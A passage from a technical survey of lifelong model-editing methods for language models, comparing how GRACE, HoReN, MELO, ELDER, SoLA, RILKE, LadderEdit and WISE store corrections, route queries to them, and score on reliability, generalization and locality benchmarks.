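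Taken literally, the split rule fails when the same fact changes twice. If a developer stores "Andy Burnham" and later enters his successor for the same question, d is 0, both radii become 0, and neither edit can apply. The developer has to delete the old entry first. This is easy because, as Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) point out in *TANSAR*, deleting an entry restores the unedited layer for that key.

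### The first experiments, and DEFER

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three tasks. They corrected a T5 model with 60 million parameters on ZsRE questions, GPT-2 XL on false sentences in short biographies, and a BERT classifier on the topics of US Supreme Court rulings, whose labels had shifted over the decades.

Because SERAC needs training edits, *Aging with GRACE* compares GRACE with DEFER, an adaptation of SERAC that trains only on the edits as they arrive. Like SERAC, DEFER has two parts, here one-layer networks attached to the same layer as GRACE. The first estimates whether to override the base model, and the second computes the replacement vector.

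The table gives scores measured after the whole sequence of edits, first on the model's original test data and then on the edits. The biography task uses perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Unedited | DEFER | GRACE | GRACE's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE (F1) | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 137 for 1,000 edits |
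| Court rulings (accuracy) | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 252 for 381 edits |
| Biographies (perplexity) | 15.98 / 132.7 | 8,183.7 / 133.3 | 15.84 / 7.14 | 1,341 for 1,392 edits |

DEFER's ZsRE scores are identical to the unedited model's, so it appears to have corrected nothing. On biographies, it left the edited sentences as improbable as before and ruined the model's predictions on ordinary web text. DEFER lacks SERAC's trained scope classifier and separate language model, so its failure is weak evidence about SERAC, even though later papers often cite DEFER as a version of it.

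GRACE did far better, but accuracy on the older court rulings still fell from 0.99 to 0.81, which means the codebook was changing answers that should have stayed the same.

The 137 keys for 1,000 ZsRE edits are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem, because the edits were 200 questions in five wordings each. For example, GRACE stored five ways of asking which war Carlos W. Colby fought in under one key. It could expand the key's radius to cover these wordings because it had received them as edits, whereas most developers will enter a correction once and hope that it covers the other wordings.

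In a separate experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues held some rewordings out of the edits. GRACE scored higher on these as it received more edits, and it did best in the middle layers of T5. In one run with a small starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of the unseen rewordings eventually fell within the radius of some key. So GRACE could generalize to some extent, at least on T5 and after edits on several wordings of each question.

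### An edit that only its own wording can find

The result did not carry over to larger models that generate text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GRACE in *WISE*, a paper on their own system, which keeps edits in a separate copy of one layer. They gave GRACE each ZsRE fact in a single wording. On LLaMA-2-7B, generalization was 0.36 after one edit, 0.16 after ten and 0.08 after 1,000. On Mistral-7B, it was 0.02 after 1,000 edits. Reliability stayed at 0.93 or higher throughout, and locality was perfect.

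Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, found the same on a newer model. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE had a reliability of 0.99, a generalization of 0.05 and a locality of 1.00. The perfect locality is less impressive than it seems, because GRACE's router rarely fires and so has few chances to change unrelated outputs.

One cause is that the radii shrink. Over 15 consecutive edits, Wang and colleagues saw the radii decay exponentially as conflicting edits repeatedly split them. They also tried initial radii from 1 to 500, and generalization was low every time. But splitting cannot be the whole explanation, because generalization was only 0.36 with a single edit in memory, before any split had happened. That is no better than the unedited model's accuracy on this dataset.

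The other possible cause is the hidden state used as the key. T5's encoder, where GRACE did well, lets every token draw on the whole question. In LLaMA and similar models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, and the last token's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word. Two questions with the same meaning can therefore end in quite different states. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) measured this in CodeLlama, a model for writing programs. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings and to unrelated requests overlapped so heavily that no fixed radius could separate the rewordings from the unrelated requests.

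Fang and colleagues add a third explanation, that GRACE compares the wrong property of the hidden states. They argue that a hidden state's direction identifies the fact, while its length varies with the wording of the prompt. GRACE uses Euclidean distance, which depends on both, so the hidden state for a reworded prompt can point in almost the same direction as the key and still be far from it.

An ablation supports them. When GRACE used the average hidden state of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens instead of the last token's alone, generalization at 1,000 edits was still only 0.07. It rose to 0.33 when all vectors were also scaled to length 1.

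### How HoReN finds the edit

HoReN (Hopfield Retrieval with Normalized representations) keeps GRACE's codebook in one layer but changes how a query finds its entry. It has no radii that can shrink. Each query goes through these steps:

1. Average the hidden states of the last part of the prompt, usually 60% of the tokens, and scale the result to length 1. Call it q.
2. Move q slightly towards the stored keys that it already resembles.
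3. Compute the cosine similarity between the moved q and every key, and take the highest.
4. If it exceeds a threshold c, add that entry's value to the layer's output at the last prompt token. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cosine threshold c is 0.85. This threshold works like a radius, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of 0.55. Unlike in GRACE, this distance depends only on direction and is the same for every entry.

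The second step comes from Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory that restores a stored pattern from a noisy version of it by moving the noisy version towards the pattern. Let K be the matrix whose rows are the stored keys. HoReN computes

p = softmax(β q Kᵀ)

q_new = normalize(p K)

q ← normalize((1 − γ) q + γ q_new)

The softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. A large β concentrates the weight on the most similar key. The vector q_new is the weighted average of the keys, scaled to length 1, and γ sets how far the query moves towards it. Fang and colleagues take one step with β = 20 and γ = 0.1, and call the step damped because γ is small.

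In an invented example, two stored keys are at right angles, (1, 0, 0) for the Burnham edit and (0, 1, 0) for another. A rewording of the Burnham question has cosine 0.83 with its own key and 0.56 with the other. The softmax gives the Burnham key more than 99% of the weight, so the step moves the query towards that key and raises their cosine to 0.86. This is high enough for the router to apply the edit, which it would not have done at 0.83.

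A question about the colour of the sky might have a cosine of 0.2 with the Burnham key and 0.1 with the other. One step raises its cosine with the Burnham key to 0.30, still far too low to trigger the Burnham edit. But if HoReN repeated the step ten times, the cosine would reach 0.86 and the question would trigger the edit.

This is why HoReN stops after one step. Without damping, each update replaces the query with a weighted average of the stored keys, whatever the query was about. Fang and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind keep lowering an energy function,

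E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β q·kᵢ)

and that the query settles at a point among the keys where the update no longer changes it. Nothing in the process allows a query to remain outside. In their experiments, locality was about 0.95 with two steps, 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more. The proof covers the plain update without damping or scaling, so it explains the danger of many steps but puts no bound on the errors of the single damped step that HoReN takes. The authors list this gap among their limitations.

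In the ablation at 1,000 edits, adding the Hopfield step raised generalization from 0.33 to 0.93 with almost no loss of locality. This effect is surprisingly large, since with γ = 0.1 the step turns the query by little more than 6 degrees at most. For a query that moves straight towards one key, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82, so most of the missed rewordings must have been just short of the threshold. The ablation held the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show whether a lower threshold without the Hopfield step would have done nearly as well.

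Scaling the vectors to length 1 is essential. When Fang and colleagues applied the Hopfield step to vectors of their original length, locality fell to 0.07.

They also tried replacing each value vector with a low-rank adapter. This needed eight times as many parameters and improved no metric by more than 0.01. As with SERAC on hard questions about edited facts, the difficulty was in finding the right edit rather than applying it.

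### Up to 50,000 edits

Fang and colleagues compared HoReN with GRACE, WISE and two weight editors, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit. UltraEdit computes each weight change directly from one pass through the model and keeps running statistics of the hidden states to keep later changes in proportion. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality on ZsRE with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Method | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
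|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.06 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.36 / 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.18 / 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.42 |
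| HoReN | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.96 |

ROME, which was designed for single edits, had fallen to 0.03 or less on all three metrics after 1,000 edits. After 50,000 edits, HoReN's reliability was still above 0.99 and its generalization above 0.91, but its locality had fallen to 0.89. Locality measures the share of matching tokens, so about one token in nine had changed in the answers to unrelated questions.

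Methods that edit the weights lose locality long before their edits stop working. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit still gave the new answer 95% of the time, but a third of the tokens in unrelated answers had changed. The model broke down completely between 2,000 and 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit is meant to prevent this. According to *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026), it collects hidden states from a large sample of existing knowledge, typically 100,000 texts, finds the directions that these states hardly use, and restricts every weight change to those directions. For Llama-3-8B, the preparation took about 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor. In practice the hidden states use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit has to treat small amounts as zero.

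Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to AlphaEdit computing these safe directions only once, without accounting for later edits. This is probably only part of the explanation, because AlphaEdit's formula has a separate term that penalises changes to earlier edits, as Eskandar and colleagues show. Overlooking earlier edits should also hurt reliability first, but locality fell first. Two other causes seem likely: the sample misses some of the model's knowledge, and each edit slightly affects existing knowledge along the directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused.

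HoReN loses locality much more slowly. As in SERAC, each new entry is another that an unrelated query can trigger. Fang and colleagues write that new entries don't move existing boundaries. This is true of the cosine threshold but not quite true of the Hopfield step, because the softmax weights depend on all stored keys. Abdulla and colleagues note that in Hopfield memories generally, adding one pattern changes the contribution of every other.

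The comparison also favours HoReN somewhat. Fang and colleagues chose its threshold and the share of tokens to average for each model, and tested these choices on ZsRE, while the other methods ran with their published settings. This tuning could explain a few points, but not the difference between 0.05 and 0.93.

HoReN did about as well on three other models, with generalization between 0.89 and 0.93 at 10,000 edits, but it scored only 0.66 on GPT-OSS-20B. That model splits its feed-forward layers into many experts, so the researchers had to attach the codebook to an attention layer. The threshold is 0.80 or 0.85 for LLaMA models and 0.55 or 0.60 for Qwen models, so a developer has to calibrate it for each new base model.

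### Closer questions, longer answers and repeated changes

ZsRE tests locality with questions unrelated to the edits, so their answers are easy to leave unchanged. On WikiBigEdit, Fang and colleagues took the locality questions from other facts about the edited subjects. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN's reliability was still 0.99, but its generalization was 0.75 and its locality only 0.65. AlphaEdit's locality was much lower, at 0.19, but HoReN still changed about a third of the tokens in the answers to these neighbouring questions. In the Burnham example, a question about where he went to university may be close enough to his key to trigger the edit.

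The paper attributes the drop mainly to the prompts, which are longer and more varied than ZsRE's and often mention several entities or dates. One averaged vector from one layer does not capture all of that. The paper suggests building keys from several tokens or layers.

Long answers are also difficult, because a single vector at one token has to produce the whole text. On UnKE's benchmark of free-text passages, HoReN's word overlap with the target passage (ROUGE-1, where 1 is a complete match) was 0.58 after 10 edits and 0.40 after 500. UnKE's own weight editor, built for such passages, fell from 0.45 to 0.22. HoReN declined less, but text with an overlap of 0.40 could still have many missing or wrong details.

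Its memory grows with every edit. The values take up about 4.1 million numbers per 1,000 edits, and the keys bring the total to roughly twice that. At 50,000 edits, the total is some 400 million numbers, or about a twentieth of the size of the base model. Queries also take longer. At 1,000 edits, both HoReN and GRACE needed about 100 milliseconds per query on LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 30 for AlphaEdit, which adds no extra components to run.

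HoReN has a problem of its own with facts that change more than once. When an edit matches an existing entry but has a different answer, HoReN adds a new entry and keeps the old one. This avoids GRACE's shrinking radii. But if the developer later enters the name of Burnham's successor as the answer to the same question, the memory will hold two identical keys with different values. Both keys get the same score for every query, so the scoring rule doesn't favour the newer entry.

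Abdulla and colleagues measured the effect of such leftovers in their own Hopfield memory, using questions that require several reasoning steps. About 24% of answers contradicted an edit while the outdated entries were still in memory, and none did after the researchers deleted them. Their memory differs from HoReN's, so the 24% may not carry over, but the remedy should. A developer who replaces a fact should therefore delete the old entry.

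Fang and colleagues acknowledge that HoReN does not handle conflicts over time and that it treats all edits as independent. Like SERAC, it applies only one edit per query, so it cannot combine two edits to answer a question that depends on both.

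## MELO and its successors: small adapters switched on for each query

GRACE and HoReN store one fixed vector for each edit. A low-rank adapter, which adds a matrix product BA to a layer's weight matrix W, is more flexible because its effect depends on the layer's input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 W, a rank-2 adapter has 16,384 parameters, 1/1,024 as many as W. The router switches the adapter on only when a query matches a stored edit.

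The flexibility is not always useful. Fang and colleagues found that adapters performed barely better than single vectors in HoReN, where each had to produce one short answer. An adapter is more useful when it serves many edits at once or has to produce a long passage.

### MELO: one block for a hundred edits

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the edits into batches and gives each batch its own block of a larger adapter. A block consists of p columns of B and the matching p rows of A. Training on a batch changes only that batch's block, so new edits cannot overwrite the weights that hold old ones.

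With T5-small as the base model, p is 2 and a batch has 100 edits, so 1,000 edits need ten blocks. MELO attaches them to four layers, each with 1,024 inputs and 512 outputs, which takes

4 × 10 × (1,024 × 2 + 2 × 512) = 122,880 numbers

or about 123 per edit, compared with 512 for GRACE. Training in batches also saves time. On one graphics card, MELO processed 2,464 edits a minute and GRACE 48.

MELO's router resembles GRACE's, with keys taken from the last token's hidden state at a layer below the adapters. But it groups nearby keys with the same answer into clusters, and the centre of a cluster is the average of its keys. For each query, the router

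1. finds the nearest centre,
2. loads a block of zeros if the query lies outside that cluster's radius, which leaves the layer unchanged,
3. otherwise finds the nearest key inside the cluster and loads the block trained on that key's edit.

The router only narrows the choice to a batch of a hundred edits, and the block for that batch has to produce the right answer. MELO therefore tolerates some routing errors, because a query that matches the wrong edit's key still gets the right block if the correct edit was in the same batch.

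Clusters grow and split by rules like GRACE's, but when a conflict shrinks a cluster, MELO deletes every earlier edit that now lies outside it. Larger starting radii produced fewer clusters but more conflicts, and therefore more deleted edits.

On ZsRE with T5-small, MELO's F1 score was 0.98 on the edits and 0.97 on rewordings it had not trained on. But Yu and colleagues entered half of each question's wordings as edits, so the 0.97 is weak evidence of how well MELO handles rewordings of a fact that a developer enters only once. On unrelated questions, its F1 score was 0.72, the same as Hartvigsen and colleagues measured for the unedited model. On court rulings with BERT, MELO's accuracy was 0.92 on the edits and 0.96 on older rulings, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for GRACE.

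### ELDER: a few adapters shared by all edits

MELO did much worse on a larger model. In *ELDER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured its reliability at 65% and its generalization at 43% after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. They attribute this to the clusters' hard boundaries, because a slight rewording can put a query on the wrong side of one. ELDER replaces the clusters with a router, trained together with a small, fixed set of adapters that all edits share.

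Each of six feed-forward layers gets four adapters of rank 8. The layer's router multiplies the last token's hidden state x by a matrix W_r and turns the result into four scores that add up to 1:

s = softmax(W_r x)

It then picks the two adapters with the highest scores, i and j, and adds

ΔW = s_i B_i A_i + s_j B_j A_j

to the layer's weights. Four adapters form six possible pairs, and six layers allow 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. In principle, 24 adapters can therefore give thousands of edits a combination each, and the storage for the adapters doesn't grow. Li and colleagues tested this up to 4,000 edits.

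ELDER doesn't leave the router to discover these combinations unaided. Before training, it assigns a random combination to each group of edits with the same answer. A guided loss then rewards the routers for choosing the assigned adapters:

L = L_model + λ Σ −log s

The sum runs over the assigned adapters in all six layers, and λ is 0.01. With two assigned adapters in a layer, the second term is smallest when both have a score of 0.5, so the routers learn something closer to picking a pair of adapters than to blending them in precise proportions. Without the guided loss, generalization on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B fell only from 90.2% to 87.2%, so most of ELDER's advantage over MELO must come from the shared adapters and the trained router.

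A later comparison casts doubt on that advantage. In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both systems on newer base models alongside their own system. The table gives reliability and generalization after 1,000 ZsRE edits.

| Base model | Tested by | MELO | ELDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Li and colleagues | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Li and colleagues | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
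| LLaMA-3-8B | Yu, Qiu and colleagues | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | Yu, Qiu and colleagues | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yu, Qiu and colleagues | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

MELO's results are similar in both sets of tests, but ELDER falls from far ahead of MELO to slightly behind it. The two sets use different base models, and Li and colleagues chose ELDER's number of adapters and its λ by their effect on generalization, which probably helped ELDER in their own tests. Sharing adapters is therefore less certain to help with rewordings than the original results suggest.

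When edits share adapters, each new edit retrains adapters that earlier edits rely on and can interfere with those edits. On LLaMA-3-8B, ELDER's reliability fell from 0.78 after 100 edits to 0.49 after 2,000. MELO's fell from 0.81 to 0.55 in the same test, even though its blocks are separate, so interference between edits can't be the only cause. Routing errors probably account for much of the decline in both.

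ELDER also has a deferral mechanism that determines when to leave the base model alone. It writes each query's combination of adapters as a 24-bit code, one bit per adapter, with a 1 for each of the twelve that the routers picked. The adapters stay off if this code differs from every edit's stored code in more than about 12 bits.

This threshold looks very loose. Two random combinations differ in 12 bits on average, and about 36% of random pairs differ in fewer. If the edits' codes were as random as the original assignment, almost any query would be close enough to one of several hundred codes to switch the adapters on. Either the trained routers bunch the codes together, or the adapters are on for many unrelated queries and do little harm there.

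The published scores aren't enough to tell which it is, because Li and colleagues report performance on eight general tasks instead of locality. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 32.3 on these tasks, up from 32.1 before editing. Some individual scores changed more, with recognition of names falling from 14.7 to 9.7 and sentiment analysis rising from 52.6 to 57.7. Yu, Qiu and colleagues measured locality on LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 edits, and found 0.89 for ELDER and 0.92 for MELO.

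### Moving centres and frozen keys

MELO has its own routing problem because every new key changes a cluster's average and so moves its centre. Suppose the hidden states lie on a line, new clusters start with radius 3, and three edits with the same answer arrive at 0, 4 and 8. They form one cluster with its centre at 4 and a radius of 6. Then an edit with a different answer arrives at −3. It is 7 from the centre, so it conflicts with the existing cluster and starts a new one with a radius of 3.5.

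If MELO also cuts the old radius to 3.5, the old cluster covers 0.5 to 7.5. The first edit, at 0, is then outside the old cluster and inside the new one. A user who asks the exact question from that edit will get the block for a different answer, unless both edits share a block. The edit at 8 is no longer inside any cluster.

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, counted how often MELO loads a different adapter from the one it trained for an edit. On the court rulings with BERT, these mismatches became more common as the cluster centres moved more often, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited rulings. This is consistent with their explanation, but they varied the number of moves by changing the cluster radius, which also changes how often edits conflict, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

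SoLA trains a separate adapter of rank 4 for each editing task and stores a key for every example in the task, rather than using cluster centres. It then freezes both the adapter and the keys. For each query, SoLA finds the nearest key and loads its adapter if the distance is below 0.01. An edited question always has distance 0 from its own key, so later edits cannot switch it to another adapter unless they have the same key.

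SoLA's accuracy was about 0.95 on edited rulings and 0.97 on older ones, slightly better than MELO's. (The main results table appears to have these two column headings swapped, judging by the paper's other tables.) After 1,392 edits to GPT2-XL on the biography task, perplexity was 1.01 on the corrected sentences and 15.15 on ordinary web text, where Hartvigsen and colleagues had measured 15.98 before editing. But perplexity on sentences that were already correct was 7.35, compared with 2.66 for MELO.

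Luo and colleagues report no score for rewordings. They offer a two-dimensional plot in which the hidden states of five questions lie near those of their rewordings. The plot doesn't establish that the rewordings would activate the right adapters, because SoLA requires a rewording to come within 0.01 of a key. MELO's starting radius is 1 for BERT and 75 for T5-small. The two systems may measure distance differently, but SoLA's threshold looks tight enough to cause many missed activations.

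Frozen keys also make an edit easy to undo. If the developer deletes a key, its adapter no longer loads and the base model answers again. The unedited T5 placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. The edit changed the answer to Cancer, and deleting the key changed it back to Hydra. Luo and colleagues deleted four edits this way and checked that a fifth still worked.

They call this the first reversible model editing, but deleting an entry from GRACE's codebook has the same effect. If the developer has stored the Burnham edit in three wordings, undoing it requires deleting all three keys, because any that remain can still load the adapter.

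### RILKE: long answers from a small change

RILKE (Representation Intervention for Lifelong Knowledge Control) changes the hidden state itself instead of adding to a weight matrix. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each edit gets a small module that turns the hidden state h into

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The four rows of R are directions in the hidden state. Rh gives the current values along those directions, and Ah + b gives the edit's target values. Rᵀ maps the difference back to the hidden state, leaving everything perpendicular to the four directions unchanged. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the module has about 33,000 parameters. Because the change depends on h, it can differ from token to token, unlike a fixed vector.

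The training loss has two parts. The first raises the probability of the target answer. The second adds random noise to the hidden state and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions, so that the module also works for rewordings whose hidden states are close to the original's. After 1,000 edits, the second part raised the semantic similarity between answers to reworded questions and the target text from 0.909 to 0.963.

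The router compares the query's last hidden state with those of all edited questions. It picks the question with the highest cosine similarity and applies that question's module if the similarity exceeds 0.9.

Liu and colleagues tested RILKE on UnKE's free-text passages. The table gives the overlap with the target passage (ROUGE-L) after 1,000 edits, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

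| Base model | Edited questions | Rewordings | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.633 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.998 | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.712 |

On the same Llama model, GRACE scored 0.763 on edited questions and 0.144 on rewordings, while UnKE's weight editor scored at most 0.08 on either. Long passages are a case where a more flexible override module does help. However, the module takes 58 seconds to train per edit, so 1,000 edits take about 16 hours.

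RILKE did less well on short questions. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to the Llama model, reliability was 0.99, generalization 0.71 and locality 0.94. On Qwen, the figures were 0.98, 0.70 and 0.86. With 15,000 ZsRE edits in memory, the router ranked the right edit first only 51% of the time. A document-retrieval system with an extra ranking step did so 48% of the time, so the task is hard for other methods too.

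Some errors come from words that matter little to the question. For example, the query "What does the evidence suggest about Žarko Petan's profession?" went to a group of edits that included a question about the evidence for Vera Dua's birthplace.

False activations may be more common than the tests indicate. Every module stayed off for more than 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions, but exam questions rarely resemble the edits. In a harder case, Liu and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.93 between an edited question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion and one about William Watson's achievements in medicine. They present this as a success because a true rewording scored 0.98. But 0.93 is above the threshold of 0.9, so the question about Watson would trigger the correction about Bae unless the memory also held a closer edit.

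### LadderEdit: shrinking adapters that outgrow the model

If every edit has its own adapter, the adapters eventually take up more space than the model. In Yu, Qiu and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, a rank-8 adapter has 5.05 million parameters, so the adapters for 10,000 edits take up 100.93 GB. The base model takes up about 16 GB at the same precision.

LadderEdit compresses each adapter after training it. A rank-8 update can be written as a sum of eight rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

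BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ

Keeping only the first piece takes an eighth of the space. LadderEdit estimates how many pieces an edit needs from the size of the remaining pieces and the margin by which the full adapter passes a set of test questions. It then tests the compressed version on the edited question, rewordings and unrelated questions, and adds pieces until it passes or reaches rank 8.

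Rank 1 was enough for 79% of 1,000 ZsRE edits, and another 16% needed rank 2. One edit was meant to make the model name Spartak Myjava as a footballer's club. The model answered "FC Spartak Mytishchi" at rank 1 and gave the right club at rank 2.

At 10,000 edits, compression reduced storage from 100.93 GB to 19.44 GB, a factor of 5.2, though the adapters still took up more space than the model. The paper also reports a factor of 11.8 at 50,000 edits. This can't be right for the same adapters, because even storing every edit at rank 1 would reduce storage by only a factor of 8.

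Some edits stop working after compression. Of 512 CounterFact edits, about 39 that worked at full size failed at rank 1, compared with 11 at rank 2 and two at rank 4. On ZsRE the numbers were about 17, three and one. Yu, Qiu and colleagues call these failures false retirements. The paper gives no rate for false retrievals, in which the router picks the wrong edit.

The main tests gave LadderEdit the right adapter for each question, so they could not measure false retrievals. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, LadderEdit scored 0.95 for reliability, 0.91 for generalization and 1.00 for locality. After 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.75, 0.84 and 0.98. MELO and ELDER had to find their own adapters in the same comparison, so LadderEdit's lead over them is weak evidence of how well it would work in use.

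A separate test on ZsRE used real retrievers, which pick an edit by comparing text embeddings. The three scores were 0.90, 0.86 and 0.99 with the best retriever, and 0.85, 0.81 and 0.98 with the weakest. Scores for uncompressed adapters fell about as much with the best retriever, so the drop comes from retrieval rather than compression.

The locality of 1.00 means that answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, apparently even with an edit's adapter on, since the main tests pair every unrelated question with an edit too. A false activation may therefore do much less damage here than in SERAC, where the counterfactual model nearly always answers wrongly. This applies only to questions about other subjects, not to near misses like the one about William Watson.

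### One adapter or a mixture

MELO, SoLA, RILKE and LadderEdit use hard selection, in which the router loads one adapter or none. ELDER uses soft selection, which combines several adapters. Its main advantage is its small size. Yu, Qiu and colleagues calculate that it needs 0.08 GB at 10,000 edits.

RILKE's experiments show most clearly how sharing a module weakens edits. Liu and colleagues grouped 1,000 similar UnKE edits into 306 clusters with one module each, which reduced storage from 96 MiB to 29 MiB but lowered the semantic similarity for reworded questions from 0.963 to 0.901. They trained each module on all the edits in its cluster together. To do the same, a developer who receives edits one at a time would have to retrain the module for each new edit. In ten clusters of about 13 edits each, training on one edit after another lowered the similarity on the edited questions themselves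 from 1.000 to 0.742, because the edits overwrote one another.

ELDER still has some abrupt boundaries, which mixing adapters is meant to avoid. It keeps only the top two adapters in each layer, so a small change in the scores can replace one of them entirely, and its deferral mechanism turns the whole mixture on or off. Sharing adapters also makes an edit harder to undo, because deleting the edit's code doesn't remove its effect on the shared adapters, and a query close to another code can still switch them on.

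There is also little reason to expect mixing adapters to help with questions that depend on two edits. ELDER assigns its combinations at random, so blending the adapters for two facts may not produce an answer that uses both.

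## WISE and MEMOIR: a separate copy of a layer for edited facts

Until 2024, editors that did well on two of the three standard measures (reliability, generalization and locality) usually failed on the third. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues called this an "impossible triangle" because no method seemed able to combine all three over a long run of edits.

WISE explains the strengths and weaknesses of earlier editing methods by where each one stores new facts. Borrowing terms from psychology, it calls the base model's weights long-term memory. A fact written there can affect the answer to any wording of a question, but it also disturbs older knowledge and earlier edits. Stored hidden states, as in GRACE, are working memory. They leave the weights and unrelated answers unchanged, but each one holds the response to a particular input and helps little when the question is reworded. WISE also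 puts SERAC in this group, arguing that SERAC's small counterfactual model cannot generalize as well as the base model.

WISE is designed to have both advantages. It writes edits into a copy of a layer's weights that only some queries use. Like ELDER's shared adapters, the copy stays the same size however many edits it holds.

### The copy and its router

WISE copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, the matrix that weight editors usually change. The original W is the main memory and the copy W′ is the side memory, and training changes only W′. In LLaMA-2-7B, the copy has about 45 million entries (11,008 × 4,096), or 0.64% of the model.

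Editing one of the first two layers or the last layer worked badly, with locality falling as low as 0.096. Editing a layer about five-sixths of the way up gave roughly 80% reliability and generalization with no loss of locality.

WISE has no separate network for routing and stores no keys. It computes an activation score from the two matrices themselves:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖

Here a(x) is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes the query x. The score is the distance between the layer's two possible outputs, a(x)W′ from the side memory and a(x)W from the main one.

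Nothing guarantees that this change is large for edited questions and small for others, so WISE trains for it. Each training step uses an edited question x_e and an unrelated text x_i, and adds a margin loss to the usual loss for producing the new answer:

L = max(0, Δ(x_i) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(x_e)) + max(0, γ − (Δ(x_e) − Δ(x_i)))

The settings are α = 5, β = 20 and γ = 10. The first term penalises an unrelated score above 5, the second an edited score below 20, and the third a gap of less than 10 between them. If the unrelated text scores 8 and the edited question 15, the loss is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. When the unrelated score is at most 5 and the edited score is at least 20, the gap is at least 15, so with these settings the third term adds to the loss only when at least one of the other two does.

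After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 0.77 for reliability, 0.72 for generalization and 1.00 for locality. Without the margin loss, it scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.72. The margin loss therefore lowers reliability and generalization by seven points each, but without it, the edits change more than a quarter of the answers to unrelated prompts.

Some of WISE's generalization comes from its training data rather than its design. WISE trains each edit with ten different random ten-token openings generated by the base model. Without these openings, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalization was 0.17 lower.

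### One weak edit lowers the threshold for every query

WISE records the activation score of each edit and keeps the smallest as its threshold ε:

output = a(x)W′ if Δ(x) > ε

output = a(x)W otherwise

Suppose the memory holds several edits, including the one about Burnham, and the lowest score among them is 22. A developer then adds an edit about an obscure football club. Training ends before the edit activates strongly, and its score is only 9. The threshold drops to 9 for all queries. With invented scores, the effect might be:

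| Query | Score | Memory used at ε = 22 | Memory used at ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? | 24 | Side | Side |
| Who is the UK's deputy prime minister? | 15 | Main | Side |
| Who is the president of France? | 11 | Main | Side |
| Why is the sky blue? | 3 | Main | Main |

The two middle questions have nothing to do with the football club, but the edit about the club causes them to be sent to the side memory. Later edits cannot repair this, because they can lower the minimum but never raise it. GRACE and HoReN avoid the problem by comparing a query with each edit separately, so an edit that is hard to recognise affects only queries near its own key.

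The recorded scores can also go out of date. Each later edit changes W′, which changes the scores of earlier edits, but the published algorithm does not measure them again. An old edit's score may fall below ε, and the edit would then stop working.

A false activation does less harm here than in SERAC. The side memory starts as an exact copy of the main one, so it retains much of what the base model knows. Because the score equals the change in the layer's output, lowering the threshold adds only queries for which that output changes moderately. The deputy question may therefore still get its old answer.

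### Masks, shards and merging

If 1,000 edits all change the same 45 million numbers, later edits will overwrite earlier ones. WISE therefore divides the edits into k groups, called shards, and gives each shard its own temporary copy of W. For each copy, it draws a random mask that lets training change a fraction ρ of the entries and freezes the rest.

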